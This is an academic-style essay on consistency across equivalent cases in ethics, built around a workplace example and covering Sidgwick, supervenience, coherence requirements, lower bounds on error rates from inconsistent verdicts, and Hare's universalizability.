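# Consistency across equivalent cases as a requirement of ethical reasoning

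## Cases, verdicts and what makes two cases alike

Consistency across equivalent cases is the ethical requirement that a person who judges one situation make a compatible judgment about every other situation like it in the respects that matter. The familiar slogan is "treat like cases alike", and Zaibert (2021) writes in *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* that the principle's appeal "verges on the axiomatic, or on the platitudinous". A case is a situation that calls for a moral judgment, including its facts and the people in it, and a verdict is the judgment that some act is required, permitted or forbidden. The principle requires verdicts to fit together but does not determine which verdict is correct, and much of the dispute about it is over whether such a requirement can matter in its own right.

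Two hypothetical cases arise in one workplace. A driver confides to Ines, who does the payroll, that he has been drinking before his shifts, and she tells the transport manager. A machinist confides to Tomasz, who works in the warehouse, that she has been taking the guard off her press to work faster, and he tells the shift supervisor. The director of the firm thinks that Ines was permitted to speak but that Tomasz was not, because he betrayed a trust. What would justify the different verdicts?

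Several things might. Perhaps the missing guard could hurt only the machinist herself, whereas the driver put everyone on the road at risk. Perhaps Tomasz had given his word and Ines had merely listened. Perhaps he could have talked the machinist round and didn't try. Other differences look hopeless from the start: the director plays tennis with Ines, or she heard about Tomasz on a bad day. If she can point to nothing better than the tennis, then the two cases are relevantly alike, which is to say that they share every feature bearing on the correct verdict, and her verdicts are inconsistent, because they cannot both be correct. An onlooker can work this out without having any view on whether it is right to break a confidence to prevent a harm. (Any two cases differ somehow, and some critics conclude that the whole demand is empty; that worry belongs with the argument from fairness.)

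### Three kinds of equivalence

People who accuse a judge of inconsistency may have any of three kinds of equivalence in mind, and some are much easier to establish than others.

Sometimes a judge meets the same case in two wordings. Suppose the driver was due to make three trips that night and Ines's warning stopped two of them. The director reads in one report that the warning stopped two of the three trips, and in another that one of the three went ahead despite the warning. The facts are the same, so if she approves of Ines after the first report and condemns her after the second, she has given conflicting verdicts on the same act.

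Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, has a rule for the purest version of this. In the standard system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*". The rule is that if *p* and *q* are provably equivalent, then O*p* holds exactly when O*q* holds. To prove it, suppose that "if *p* then *q*" is a theorem. Every theorem is obligatory in this system, so O(if *p* then *q*). By an axiom, an obligatory conditional with an obligatory antecedent has an obligatory consequent, so if O*p* then O*q*. The same steps from "if *q* then *p*" give the converse. Both assumptions in this proof are contestable, but a logician can also adopt the rule directly, and it was arguably implicit in the much older scheme that sorts acts into obligatory, optional and impermissible. The rule covers less than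 ordinary redescription does, though, since the two reports about the van are provably equivalent only once someone adds that every trip either stopped or went ahead.

A different kind of equivalence holds between two cases that differ only in who is involved. Tomasz could be in Ines's place, with the same driver confiding in him, the same road outside, the same promises, if any, and the same knowledge of what the driver is likely to do. The only difference would be that he is Tomasz and she is Ines.

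Other cases differ in some feature that somebody claims does not matter. The two original cases involve different machines, a van and a press, and different jobs, payroll clerk and warehouseman. To treat the cases as alike, one has to hold that neither difference matters morally.

Equivalence between two wordings is the easiest to establish, because it requires only understanding the words and sometimes a little arithmetic, with no moral premise. People can still disagree about whether a phrase hints at something extra ("in spite of the warning" might suggest that Ines could have pressed harder). Exchanging the people takes more work. One has to check that nothing else changed with them, though outside thought experiments something nearly always does, and one has to accept that identity alone carries no moral weight. Setting aside a feature as irrelevant requires a moral judgment, which may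 well be the one in dispute. The director can reply that endangering yourself really is different from endangering strangers. If she is right, she was never inconsistent; otherwise, her mistake is about the moral importance of self-inflicted risk.

### Sidgwick's two wordings

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, gives the classic statement of why a verdict should stay the same when the people in a case are exchanged. He words it in two ways. In the first, whoever judges an action right for himself implicitly judges it right for all similar persons in similar circumstances. In the second, if a kind of conduct is right for me and not right for someone else, the cases must differ in something "other than the fact that I and he are different persons". He adds that a corresponding proposition holds for what people ought to do *to* different individuals.

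These are logically nearly equivalent, but people use them differently. The first starts from one verdict and extends it. If Ines thinks she was right to speak, she is committed to the same verdict about anyone relevantly like her, whether or not she has heard of Tomasz. R. M. Hare later developed this idea as universalizability. The second starts from two verdicts that differ and requires a reason for the difference. Its most important part is the closing condition, which stops anyone from meeting the requirement by saying only that Ines is Ines. She has to cite something about her nature or circumstances, and she still has plenty to choose from: that she had made no promise, that she is the driver's sister, or that she knows more than most people about how drink affects reaction times.

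Sidgwick defended only a limited form of this principle. He thought the Golden Rule, which tells people to do to others as they would have others do to them, too loose, since a man might want another's help in sin and be willing to return the favour. He also denied that A must always treat B as B may rightly treat A, because the two may differ in ways that matter. His strict version is negative: it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way in which it would be wrong for B to treat A *merely* because they are two individuals, with no difference between them that could be stated as a reasonable ground for it. He conceded that this only puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats others in a way he would complain of himself. In the workplace case, the director must explain how Tomasz's situation differs from Ines's, but the principle does not settle whether her explanation is a good one.

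Sidgwick calls it self-evident that an act cannot be right for A and wrong for B for no reason, and he supports this with a comparison to physics. A physicist can explain why one region of space contains more matter than the next only by citing an earlier arrangement that is just as unexplained. People accept such unexplained differences in physics, but not in judgments of right and wrong. Sidgwick fairly describes how most people think about morality, and his point is closely related to the thesis philosophers now call supervenience, but it will not persuade someone who doubts the principle. Zaibert describes recent challenges directed only at the claim that what is good for one agent in a situation must be good for any other agent similarly placed, rather than at morality in general. He concludes that the principle survives "in a sense", which he does not regard as an unqualified victory.

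Sidgwick also thought the principle had a practical use. People easily come to think that they ought to do what they very much want to do, and asking whether any similar person in similar circumstances ought to do it will often correct this mistake. The test can show that an act is wrong, but not that it is right. He thought Kant had missed this limit, and compared the error to treating formal logic as a complete criterion of truth. He observed that nearly everyone who acts conscientiously could sincerely will that others act on the same maxim, yet conscientious people still disagree about what each of them ought to do.

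### Verdicts and choices

Suppose the director herself hears two confidences, one in March and one in May, and the cases are relevantly alike. She reports the first but not the second. Has she been inconsistent?

Whether the director is inconsistent depends on her verdicts. In deontic logic, an act is forbidden if omitting it is required, and permitted otherwise. Permitted acts therefore include both required acts and optional ones, which are neither required nor forbidden. If the director's verdict is that a person in her position may either report or keep silent, she can hold that verdict in both March and May and act differently each time without being inconsistent.

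If she instead judged in March that reporting was required and in May that it was forbidden, she is committed to an act that is both required and forbidden, because reporting has the same status in like cases. These judgments clash only if obligations never conflict. The standard system in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry takes that assumption as an axiom, but the entry lists it among the contestable ones, and philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas reject it. "Required" in March and "optional" in May contradict each other without that assumption, since "optional" means, in part, "not required". "Permitted" in March and "required" in May need not clash, as long as "permitted" meant only "not forbidden".

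A series of choices can still be evidence about verdicts. If the director reports every culprit she dislikes and keeps quiet about every culprit who is a friend, no two of her choices contradict each other, but it would be reasonable to doubt that she really thinks both options are permitted.

### Coherence, impartiality and stubbornness

In ethics it is useful to let coherence mean more than consistency, although writers on rationality often call any clashing attitudes "incoherent", including inconsistent beliefs. A person might hold that Ines was permitted to speak, that tax evasion is forbidden and that parents are required to feed their children. These views are consistent, but none supports another. Suppose the person then comes to hold that one may break a confidence when the harm is serious and there is no gentler way to prevent it. This principle explains the verdict on Ines and bears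 on Tomasz too, and the verdicts lend it some support. The person's views were already consistent, but they are now more coherent. Coherence is a matter of degree, unlike consistency, which requires only that the verdicts can all be correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* adopts Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial in a certain respect, with regard to a certain group, if and only if her actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of the group they benefit or harm. A person is therefore impartial only in some respect and toward some group. A professor may care impartially for her five children and judge job applicants impartially on a hiring committee, while caring far more for her own children than for other people's. She is consistent in favoring her own children as long as she thinks other parents may favor theirs.

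A person can be impartial and still inconsistent. If the director settles each case by tossing a coin, her decisions favour neither Ines nor Tomasz, but she may well reach incompatible verdicts on like cases. Such impartiality is not always good, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who has promised an heirloom to one son and then flips a coin to decide which of two sons gets it. The same entry describes a court that gives every accused person a year in jail, guilty or innocent. The court treats everyone equally and is plainly unjust, but it does not violate the requirement that *like* cases receive like verdicts, because its fault is treating unlike cases the same. Any judge who gives everyone the same verdict meets that requirement, so consistency is not the whole of justice.

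Consistency can require changing one's mind. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) points out, a left-liberal will think his first belief is the bad one, an anarcho-capitalist will think it is the second, and an agnostic may have no opinion, yet all of them can agree that he should not hold both. On one prominent view of consistency requirements, Ravi can fix the problem by giving up either belief. Similarly, the director can become consistent by clearing Tomasz or condemning Ines, but either way she has to change one of her verdicts.

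### Is inconsistency a failure?

Everyone can agree, then, that something has gone wrong in Ravi's case, but it isn't clear what. Inconsistency might be a failure in itself or a sign of some other failure, and sometimes it might be neither.

Some philosophers defend the view that inconsistency is a sign of error. They hold that to be irrational in Ravi's way is to have a set of attitudes that one's reasons could not adequately support in full, whatever one's situation. Evidence never sufficiently supports both a claim and its denial, so a person who believes both must hold at least one of those beliefs without enough evidence. For the director, this would mean that the underlying problem is a poorly supported verdict about Ines or Tomasz, and that the clash between the verdicts is useful because it reveals this problem.

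Critics reply with cases in which each attitude is acceptable but the combination isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives a numerical example. Suppose your evidence permits a confidence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in some claim, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in its denial. If you settle on 0.61 for the claim and 0.40 for the denial, each figure is permitted, but they add up to 1.01, and the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. If evidence can be permissive in this way, which some philosophers deny, the fault cannot lie in either figure alone. A moral case can have the same structure. Suppose the van and the press pose equally serious dangers, and a reasonable person could judge danger of that degree either just grave enough to justify breaking a confidence or just short of it. The director judges it grave enough for Ines but not for Tomasz. Either verdict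 would have been reasonable alone, but holding both still looks like a mistake.

Some inconsistencies may not be failures. In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but also writes that the book doubtless contains an error. She knows that her beliefs cannot all be true, but she is arguably not irrational. Someone who has judged several hundred cases of broken confidences is in much the same position if she stands by each verdict but suspects that one or two are wrong. If she is right, her record contains a mistaken verdict, but until somebody finds it, it is hard to say what she should do differently.

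## Why two incompatible verdicts on like cases cannot both be right

Suppose the director runs out of differences. It turns out that the missing guard put other people at risk just as the drinking did, that neither Ines nor Tomasz had promised anything, and that neither of them had a gentler way to prevent the harm. She still thinks that Ines was permitted to speak and Tomasz was not. The simplest objection is that she must be mistaken about one of them:

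1. The non-moral features of a case determine which verdict on it is correct.
2. The two cases share all the features that determine this.
3. So whichever verdict is correct for one case is correct for the other.
4. "Permitted" and "not permitted" cannot both be correct for cases that have the same correct verdict.
5. So at least one of the director's verdicts is wrong.

None of these steps depends on whether people may break a confidence to prevent harm. She is wrong about Tomasz if they may do so in circumstances like these, and wrong about Ines if they may not. The conclusion is that "at least one" verdict is wrong, because in some pairs both can be. If she had held that Ines was required to speak and Tomasz was forbidden to, she would be wrong about both if speaking was optional.

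In practice the director will attack step 2 by looking for one more difference between the cases. Step 4 follows from logic alone when the verdicts are "permitted" and "not permitted", but when they are "required" and "forbidden" it also assumes that duties never conflict. Step 1 assumes that every case has one correct verdict, which some pluralists about value deny. It also relies on supervenience.

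### Supervenience

Supervenience is the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates it with a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it matched the first in the amount stolen, the method, the trust customers placed in the manager, what he did with the money and all the consequences.

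Versions of the thesis differ in how far that "could" reaches. Let F be any moral property, and let G stand for properties in the base, the class of properties on which the moral ones supervene. Strong supervenience is the claim that, necessarily, if anything has F, then it has some G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. In symbols:

□∀x[Fx → ∃G(Gx ∧ □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

Weak supervenience drops the second "necessarily", so it allows one possible world where acts are right exactly when they maximize happiness and another where they are right exactly when they satisfy Kant's categorical imperative, as long as like acts get the same verdict within each world. Strong supervenience rules this out. Ines and Tomasz are in the same world, so the weak thesis is enough for the argument against the director. A critic who tests the director with an invented case ("what if the driver had been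 your brother?") needs a stronger thesis, because the invented case never happened.

Supervenience does not apply directly to the director's two cases, since two real cases always differ in some non-moral respect. It does imply that some set of non-moral features is enough to settle the verdict, so any two cases that share that set must get the same verdict. Which features belong in the set is a moral question that supervenience does not answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the thesis is compatible even with the view that everyone ought always to do what I want. If the non-moral features included the property of being Ines, which only one person can have, she and Tomasz would always differ in those features, and the thesis would allow any pair of verdicts on the two. A natural remedy is to admit only repeatable properties, those that different individuals could share.

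Gideon Rosen calls supervenience "the least controversial thesis in metaethics", and philosophers commonly endorse it without much argument. Those who do argue for it often start from examples. Exactly similar acts must be alike in being right or wrong, whether the case is the bank manager's, genocide or insulting a neighbour's hat, and it would be odd to accept many such connections without a general thesis to explain them. Sidgwick's refusal to accept unexplained variation in right and wrong also supports the thesis. R. M. Hare added that if someone called one act right and an exactly similar act wrong, her listeners would be puzzled, and if she persisted they might suspect that she was misusing the words. Many philosophers conclude that moral concepts alone make supervenience true. That may be too quick, since people might find the thesis so obvious that confusion seems the most charitable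 explanation for denying it.

Using moral supervenience to defend the consistency requirement risks circularity. Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, lists a "consistency argument" for supervenience alongside arguments from grounding and from conceivability, and some philosophers explain supervenience by treating "treat like cases alike" as itself an ethical requirement. Someone who believes in supervenience only because she accepts that requirement can't use supervenience to defend it. The bank manager example seems to avoid this problem because it concerns the acts and mentions nobody who judges them.

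Much of the dissent is about how strong the thesis is. Rosen rejects strong supervenience if "necessarily" means metaphysical necessity. He thinks basic moral principles could have been different in some very remote possibilities, though people rightly hold them fixed when they ask what would happen if some ordinary fact changed. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that utilitarianism and Kantianism are each conceivable, and that what is conceivable is generally possible, so worlds otherwise alike could differ in which theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an analogy. Someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can conceive of its having 100 protons or 110, but she doesn't think one plutonium atom could have 100 and another 110. Even if Rosen and Hattiangadi are right, their arguments don't help the director, because neither gives any reason to think moral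 principles change between the payroll office and the warehouse.

Other doubts are more fundamental. Joseph Raz is suspicious of the thesis because it explains so little. Alison Hills suggests that some moral differences seem inconceivable only because people find it distasteful to imagine them. Jonathan Dancy and Debbie Roberts appeal to "thick" concepts such as courage, which both describe and evaluate. They grant that otherwise identical acts cannot differ in rightness, but they doubt that non-moral facts can always explain why an act was courageous or disloyal. If they are right, Ines and Tomasz might match in every non-moral respect while only Tomasz was disloyal, which would give the director the difference she needs. This is hard to believe. If anything, it is harder to imagine that only one of two otherwise identical acts is brave than that only one is right.

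### Counting the errors

We can calculate a minimum error rate from inconsistent verdicts without knowing which verdicts are correct. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 100 pairs of like cases, and 30 of the pairs are inconsistent. Each inconsistent pair contains at least one wrong verdict and no verdict belongs to two pairs, so at least 30 of the 200 verdicts, or 15 percent, are wrong. In general, if a share *d* of *N* pairs is inconsistent, at least *dN* of the 2*N* verdicts are wrong, which is a share of at least *d*/2.

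Clashing pairs can be counted as separate errors only if no verdict belongs to more than one pair. If a judge permits the act in 30 like cases and forbids it in one more, there are 30 clashing pairs, but a single mistake could account for all of them. When someone judges *k* descriptions of one case, the correct verdict is the same for every description, so only verdicts that agree with one another can be right together. If the largest agreeing group has *m* members, at least *k* − *m* verdicts are wrong. For example, if someone judges six wordings and answers "required" twice, "optional" twice and "forbidden" twice, at least four of the verdicts are wrong.

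Similar reasoning works even for judges who never hear the same case. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (2014) applies it to courts that assign cases at random. Suppose that every case has one legally correct outcome and that the law requires a grant in 30 percent of them. A judge who grants 60 percent must then be wrong at least 30 percent of the time. The correct rate is unknown, but the court's minimum error rate is lowest if the correct rate equals the median judge's grant rate, so the court must be wrong at least that often. For seven judges with equal caseloads who grant 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 percent, the minimum is 12.9 percent. Fischman also examined 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, one granted 2 percent and another 89 percent. By this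 method, at least a fifth of the court's decisions were wrong, though the minimum is lower if the law left some cases open.

Inconsistency sets a minimum number of errors but hardly limits the maximum. If the only verdicts are "permitted" and "forbidden", each of the 30 inconsistent pairs contains exactly one error, while each of the other 70 contains either none or two. The judge may therefore have made anywhere from 30 to 170 mistakes. A perfectly consistent judge may have made anywhere from none to 200. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way. When a third judge joins who is always right, the court becomes inconsistent and its error rate falls. Spencer (2006) faced the same limit when he estimated the accuracy of juries from how often the judge in the case agreed with them. He did not assume that the judge was right, and he warned that under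 plausible conditions such estimates tend to be too high. One would expect this wherever judge and jury make the same mistake, because it counts as agreement.

Becoming consistent does not by itself reduce the number of errors. Suppose the judge settles each of the 30 inconsistent pairs by tossing a coin and applying the chosen verdict to both cases. On average, she will get both cases right in 15 pairs and both wrong in the other 15, making 30 mistakes, as many as before. If she instead reconsiders each pair and chooses the right verdict with probability *q*, she should expect 60(1 − *q*) mistakes, which is fewer than 30 only if *q* is above one half.

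### Error and irrationality

Two asylum judges who would decide the same application differently cannot both be right, but neither has to be irrational, because neither holds both verdicts. The director holds two incompatible verdicts herself, and many philosophers think this is a failing in addition to whatever mistake she has made about Ines or Tomasz.

The further failing can occur even when both verdicts are correct. Suppose the machinist had endangered only herself and this does justify the different verdicts, but the director overlooks it and believes the cases are alike in every way that matters. The director's only false belief may be the one about likeness, but that belief and her two verdicts still cannot all be true. According to James Klagge's *ascriptive* version of supervenience, anyone who treats two circumstances as morally different while believing them identical in all base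 respects thereby makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four things this mistake could be: she might have judged something falsely, judged without justification, contradicted the meaning of moral words, or judged in an ethically objectionable way.

What should she give up? Philosophers who follow John Broome call a requirement "wide-scope" if it prohibits a combination of attitudes, a usage that *Reasons and Rationality* adopts. The director's would be:

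Rationality requires you not to (judge that Ines was permitted, judge that Tomasz was not, and believe that the cases are relevantly alike).

She can comply by dropping any of the three. Under a narrow-scope requirement, she would have to clear Tomasz too if she judges that Ines was permitted and believes the cases are alike. That is a problem if her verdict on Ines was baseless, because she would then be bound to repeat the mistake. The wide-scope version fits the error argument better, because that argument shows only that something in the combination is false. It can seem too lenient, since the director could satisfy it by deciding, for convenience, that the cases differ. But a defender can answer that she would then violate a different norm, that of believing what the evidence supports.

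Niko Kolodny doubts that there are any such requirements. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* he calls the idea that people must have formally coherent beliefs and intentions, as such, the "Myth of Formal Coherence". The disagreement is clearest if the director resolves the clash by abandoning her well-supported verdict and keeping the baseless one. Someone who believes in coherence requirements will say that she has improved in one respect and got worse in another, while on a view like Kolodny's she has only got worse.

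Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, tries to define incoherence without deciding whether people always have reason to avoid it. He proposes that attitudes are jointly incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them is disposed to give up at least one under "full transparency", which means she knows and consciously believes that she holds them all, without self-deception or mental division. He thinks people violate coherence requirements mainly when transparency fails. In one of his examples, a philosopher planning his Saturday prefers working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on the article. He can keep these preferences as long as he compares two options at a time, but if he announced all three together it would sound like a joke. It would sound equally odd if the director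 said, "The cases are alike in every way that matters, Ines was permitted to speak, and Tomasz wasn't."

Whether a judge who has not noticed the likeness is irrational depends on what she already believes. Perhaps the director believes that the two dangers were equal, that neither listener had made a promise and that nothing else matters, but has never considered these beliefs together. Worsnip's test should then count her as incoherent, because she would give up at least one of her beliefs or verdicts if she did. But perhaps she has never considered whether the cases are alike, or has wrongly decided that they are not. Then she isn't irrational by this test, because under full transparency she would learn about her own attitudes but nothing new about the warehouse. One of her verdicts is still wrong, and she may be careless if a minute's comparison would have revealed the likeness. It is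 harder to excuse her for not seeing that one trip went ahead if two out of three were stopped than for not seeing how a press resembles a van.

### If there are no moral truths

The error argument depends on there being correct verdicts, which some philosophers doubt. Expressivists hold that moral judgments express desire-like attitudes or plans rather than beliefs about moral facts, but they can still object to the director. On their view, judging that Ines was permitted to speak is, roughly, accepting a standard that tolerates speaking in circumstances like hers, while condemning Tomasz is accepting a standard that rules it out in the same circumstances. Nobody can coherently accept both. *Disagreement as Interpersonal Incoherence* (Worsnip 2019) treats disagreement between two people as joint incoherence in their attitudes. On that account, two people can disagree about Tomasz even if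 there is no moral fact for either to get wrong, and the director's two standards conflict in the same way within one person.

The numbers are the same under this restatement. The judge with 30 inconsistent pairs would have to withdraw at least 30 of her 200 verdicts for the rest to be consistent. The judge with *k* descriptions and a largest agreeing group of *m* would have to withdraw *k* − *m*. An expressivist can accept all this without claiming that the withdrawn verdicts were false.

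Expressivists also need to explain why attitudes should be consistent at all. Hare answered that people use moral language to teach their standards, and learners need a recognizable pattern. Simon Blackburn answers that moral attitudes are supposed to guide decisions, and Allan Gibbard appeals to a norm of consistency in plans. Critics reply that teaching and deciding require consistency only across situations fairly close to real ones, not across every possible world. This is a good objection to the claim that expressivists can explain supervenience in its full strength, but the director's cases are real, so the practical explanations easily cover them. A harder question for the director's critics is why a planner must be consistent about situations she will never face, such as being a warehouseman. A believer in moral truth can answer that one of the verdicts is false, while an expressivist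 has to appeal to what plans and standards are for, which is less decisive.

### The preface paradox

A careful judge who has given 200 verdicts and is 95 percent confident of each should expect about ten of them to be wrong. If her errors are independent, the chance that she has made none is about 1 in 28,500. So she reasonably believes that at least one verdict is wrong while still holding all 200, and these 201 beliefs cannot all be true. This is the preface paradox again, with verdicts in place of the claims in a book. It would be absurd for her to withdraw every verdict and arrogant to claim that she never errs. But if she may knowingly hold inconsistent beliefs, we need a reason why the director may not.

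An inconsistent set of 201 beliefs requires much less doubt about each belief than a contradictory pair does. The uncertainty of a belief is 1 minus the believer's confidence in it, and the uncertainties of a set of beliefs add up to the expected number of false ones. If the beliefs cannot all be true, at least one is false, so the uncertainties must add up to at least 1. Spread evenly across 201 beliefs, that is about half a percentage point of doubt each. With two contradictory beliefs, the person must have a confidence of 50% or less in at least one of them.

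Taking supervenience for granted, the director has three beliefs to consider: the two verdicts and the belief that the cases are alike. If she is 90 percent sure of each verdict, she can be at most 20 percent sure that the cases are alike. If she is practically certain that they are alike, as she would be with two wordings of one report, her confidence in at least one verdict must fall to about 50 percent or lower. A judge who seriously doubts that the cases are alike may reasonably keep both verdicts for now.

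Not all general accounts of coherence support this contrast. Fullhart and Martinez, in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, hold that attitudes are coherent, roughly, when it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world. Rosa, in *Coherence and Knowability*, holds that incoherent attitudes are defective because they cannot all amount to knowledge. Taken at face value, both accounts count the careful judge as incoherent along with the director, since her 201 beliefs cannot all be true or all be known. Worsnip leaves open whether coherence requires logical consistency. His test seems to separate the judge from the director, because people calmly admit, with all their opinions in view, that some of those opinions are probably mistaken. The problem is sharper for coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. *Coherentism and inconsistency* examines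 whether they can make consistency necessary for coherence and still allow that some inconsistent beliefs are justified.

The *d*/2 bound limits the careful judge's excuse. Suppose her 200 verdicts fall into 100 pairs of like cases, and a colleague who has checked them tells her that 30 pairs are inconsistent, but not which ones. She has no reason to single out any verdict for withdrawal. She can't remain 95 percent confident of each, however, because she would then expect ten mistakes, and she now knows that there are at least 30. Her average confidence should be no higher than 85 percent.

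## Universalizability: how giving a reason commits a judge to other cases

R. M. Hare could not have used the error argument as it stands, because he did not believe there were moral facts for the director to get wrong. His complaint would be about what she committed herself to by making any judgment of Ines. He developed this argument over three decades, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), the paper "Universalisability" (1955), *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981).

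Hare starts from the claim that people judge an act because of its features. Suppose the director approves of Ines because the driver was endangering other people, Ines had promised nothing, and there was no gentler way to stop him. None of these features is unique to Ines or that night, so all of them could recur in a warehouse. If they do, and they were the director's whole reason, she is committed to approving of Tomasz too. She can avoid this only by adding to her reason something that was true in Ines's case but not in his, or by withdrawing her approval of Ines.

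The word "whole" matters because one shared feature does not commit her to anything, since other features may differ. Particularists, who think that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, will insist on this. She also does not have to be able to state her reason. Lemasters's *Hare on Universalizability* quotes Hare as requiring a judge who separates similar-looking cases to produce a principle "or admit the existence of" one. The director may therefore say that something about Tomasz makes the difference even if she cannot yet identify it, but she may not say that nothing does.

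Hare (1963), in *Descriptive Meaning*, argues that this is a matter of logic by comparing moral words with ordinary descriptive ones. Someone who calls a tomato red and then denies that an exactly similar tomato is red has not mastered the word. Every descriptive judgment about a single thing carries this commitment, Hare argues, and moral judgments carry it too because they have descriptive content. The one large difference is that the rule behind "red" only fixes what the word means, whereas the rule behind "Ines ought to have spoken" is a moral principle, which other people can reject without misusing English. Two people with opposed principles can both be speaking properly, and each has to be consistent only with their own. This is why Hare (1963) can say that nothing substantially moral follows from the thesis.

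The features that recur across cases may include facts about the person. Don Locke, one of the critics Lemasters discusses, imagines a man who thinks he ought to see a production of *Hamlet* because he will enjoy it. The man is committed to saying the same of anyone else who would enjoy it, but he isn't committed to any view about people who find Shakespeare dull.

### Universal and general principles

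A principle is universal, in Hare's sense, if it refers to no individual. It is general, as opposed to specific, if it covers a wide class of people or acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* regards his clarity about this distinction as his most important indisputable contribution, and says that confusing the two causes trouble in Aristotle and Kant. A rule against lying to a court is more specific than a rule against lying and more general than a rule against lying to a court under oath, but all three are universal because none of them names anybody. "Everyone must obey Napoleon" applies to a vast number of acts but is not universal, because it names an individual. "Everyone must obey a man like Napoleon" is universal, because "like" turns the name into a rough description of a kind of man.

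Universality, unlike generality, does not come in degrees, so the director's principle can be as detailed as she likes. It might mention the hour, the state of the roads and how often the driver had done this before. This distinction answers the complaint that consistency forces moral thought into crude rules. In a 1950 essay, Hare observed that accepting a very general command such as "never tell lies" is harder than deciding about a particular lie, because the command covers countless situations that you know nothing about. He still thought that people need simple rules. Baron, in *Richard Hare*, describes the two levels of *Moral Thinking*. The intuitive level contains the plain principles that people learn from their upbringing and mostly do well to follow. At the critical level, a principle may mention every feature that could change the conclusion.

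Allowing so much detail makes possible a trick that Bennett describes in *Moral Argument*. A judge can attach her verdict to a complete description of the act, so that her principle is that anything exactly like *this* is permitted. She can honestly accept that principle, and it seems to commit her to nothing else, because no second case will ever match. Bennett reports Hare's answer that the thesis has consequences even in a form weak enough to allow the trick. A description that names nobody also fits an imagined case in which the same people have changed places. If the director uses the trick for Ines, she must still give the same verdict on the case in which the driver does the payroll and Ines confides in him.

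### Kant's test, and "what if everyone did that?"

A maxim, which is roughly the policy a person acts on, passes Kant's test only if she could will that everyone act on it, and some maxims fail. Universalizability alone does not rule out principles in this way. "Creditors ought to imprison debtors who do not pay" and "creditors ought never to imprison anyone" both satisfy it, and a person who accepts either is committed only to applying it in every case it covers.

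Kant's example is a man who makes a promise he does not mean to keep. If everybody did so when it suited them, Kant says, promises would become "empty shams". Hare (1997), in *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?*, finds this argument weak because the man might will that people break promises in precisely his situation, where they can get away with it and the institution of promising will survive. Hare makes a similar complaint about Kant's argument against suicide. Kant seems to offer a choice between always preserving human life and destroying it whenever one likes, but there are many maxims in between, and a complicated maxim can still be universal.

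Hare nevertheless thought that Kant's formula, properly read, came close to his own view. He argued that if I will a maxim for every situation with the same universal properties, I must will it for the situations in which I occupy the other people's roles. Many Kantians would dispute this reading, which adds to Kant's test the role reversal that the thesis of universalizability alone lacks.

The everyday question "what if everyone did that?" is about the effects of a widespread practice. Suppose Ines leaves work at four to miss the traffic. If everyone left at four, the traffic would move to four and her plan would fail. She is still consistent, because she can agree that anyone may leave at four when most people leave at five. What most people do is one of the circumstances of the case. She would violate universalizability only if she denied Tomasz the same permission and could not point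 to a difference between them.

### The debtor

Hare's best-known example, from *Freedom and Reason*, has three people in it. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to exact their debts by having their debtors put in prison. Suppose that neither debtor will pay, and that B is wondering whether to have A locked up. The argument then runs as follows:

1. B judges: "I ought to put A into prison for refusing to settle his debt."
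2. This commits B to the principle that anyone in his position ought to put his debtor into prison if the debtor does not pay.
3. C is in that position, and B is C's debtor. So B must accept "C ought to put me into prison."
4. A sincere "ought" tells people what to do. So B must accept "Let C put me into prison."
5. B does not accept this, because he badly wants to stay out of prison.
6. So B cannot go on judging that he ought to put A into prison.

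Consistency takes B only as far as line 3. If he says "I ought to jail A, and C ought to jail me", he has treated like cases alike. Line 4 adds prescriptivity, Hare's doctrine that to accept an "ought" sincerely is to accept the imperative it entails. Line 5 adds a fact about what B wants, and the argument would stop there if he wanted something else.

Hare says that any fear B has of C, his own creditor, is irrelevant, and that C can be imaginary. Even if B owes nothing to anyone, his judgment about A commits him to "Let someone put me into prison if I am ever in A's situation", and he has to imagine that situation well enough to know whether he accepts this. Hare says we should ask B what he *does* say about the case in which he is the debtor, not what he *would* say if he were. B could answer the second question by saying that of course he would protest, as debtors generally do, but that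 this has no bearing on what he thinks now. His answer to the first question is an opinion he holds now, and only such an opinion can clash with his opinion about A.

B's dislike of prison explains why he cannot sincerely accept line 4, and his refusal to accept it rules out line 1. Hare does not infer from the dislike itself that B ought to spare A, because he thought it impossible to derive an "ought" from an "is".

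The result is modest. B has to give up "I ought to put A into prison", but he does not have to replace it with "I ought not to". Lemasters points out that he can call the matter morally indifferent, or decline to judge it at all, and Hare's argument will not constrain him again until he passes judgment on somebody else. B can also retreat to "I *may* put A into prison". He is then committed to "C may put me into prison", but he can accept this while hoping that C will be merciful, because it does not require C to do anything. The director's verdict on Ines was also only a permission, so although lines 1 to 3 apply to her as they do to B, she would not have to accept any imperative at line 4.

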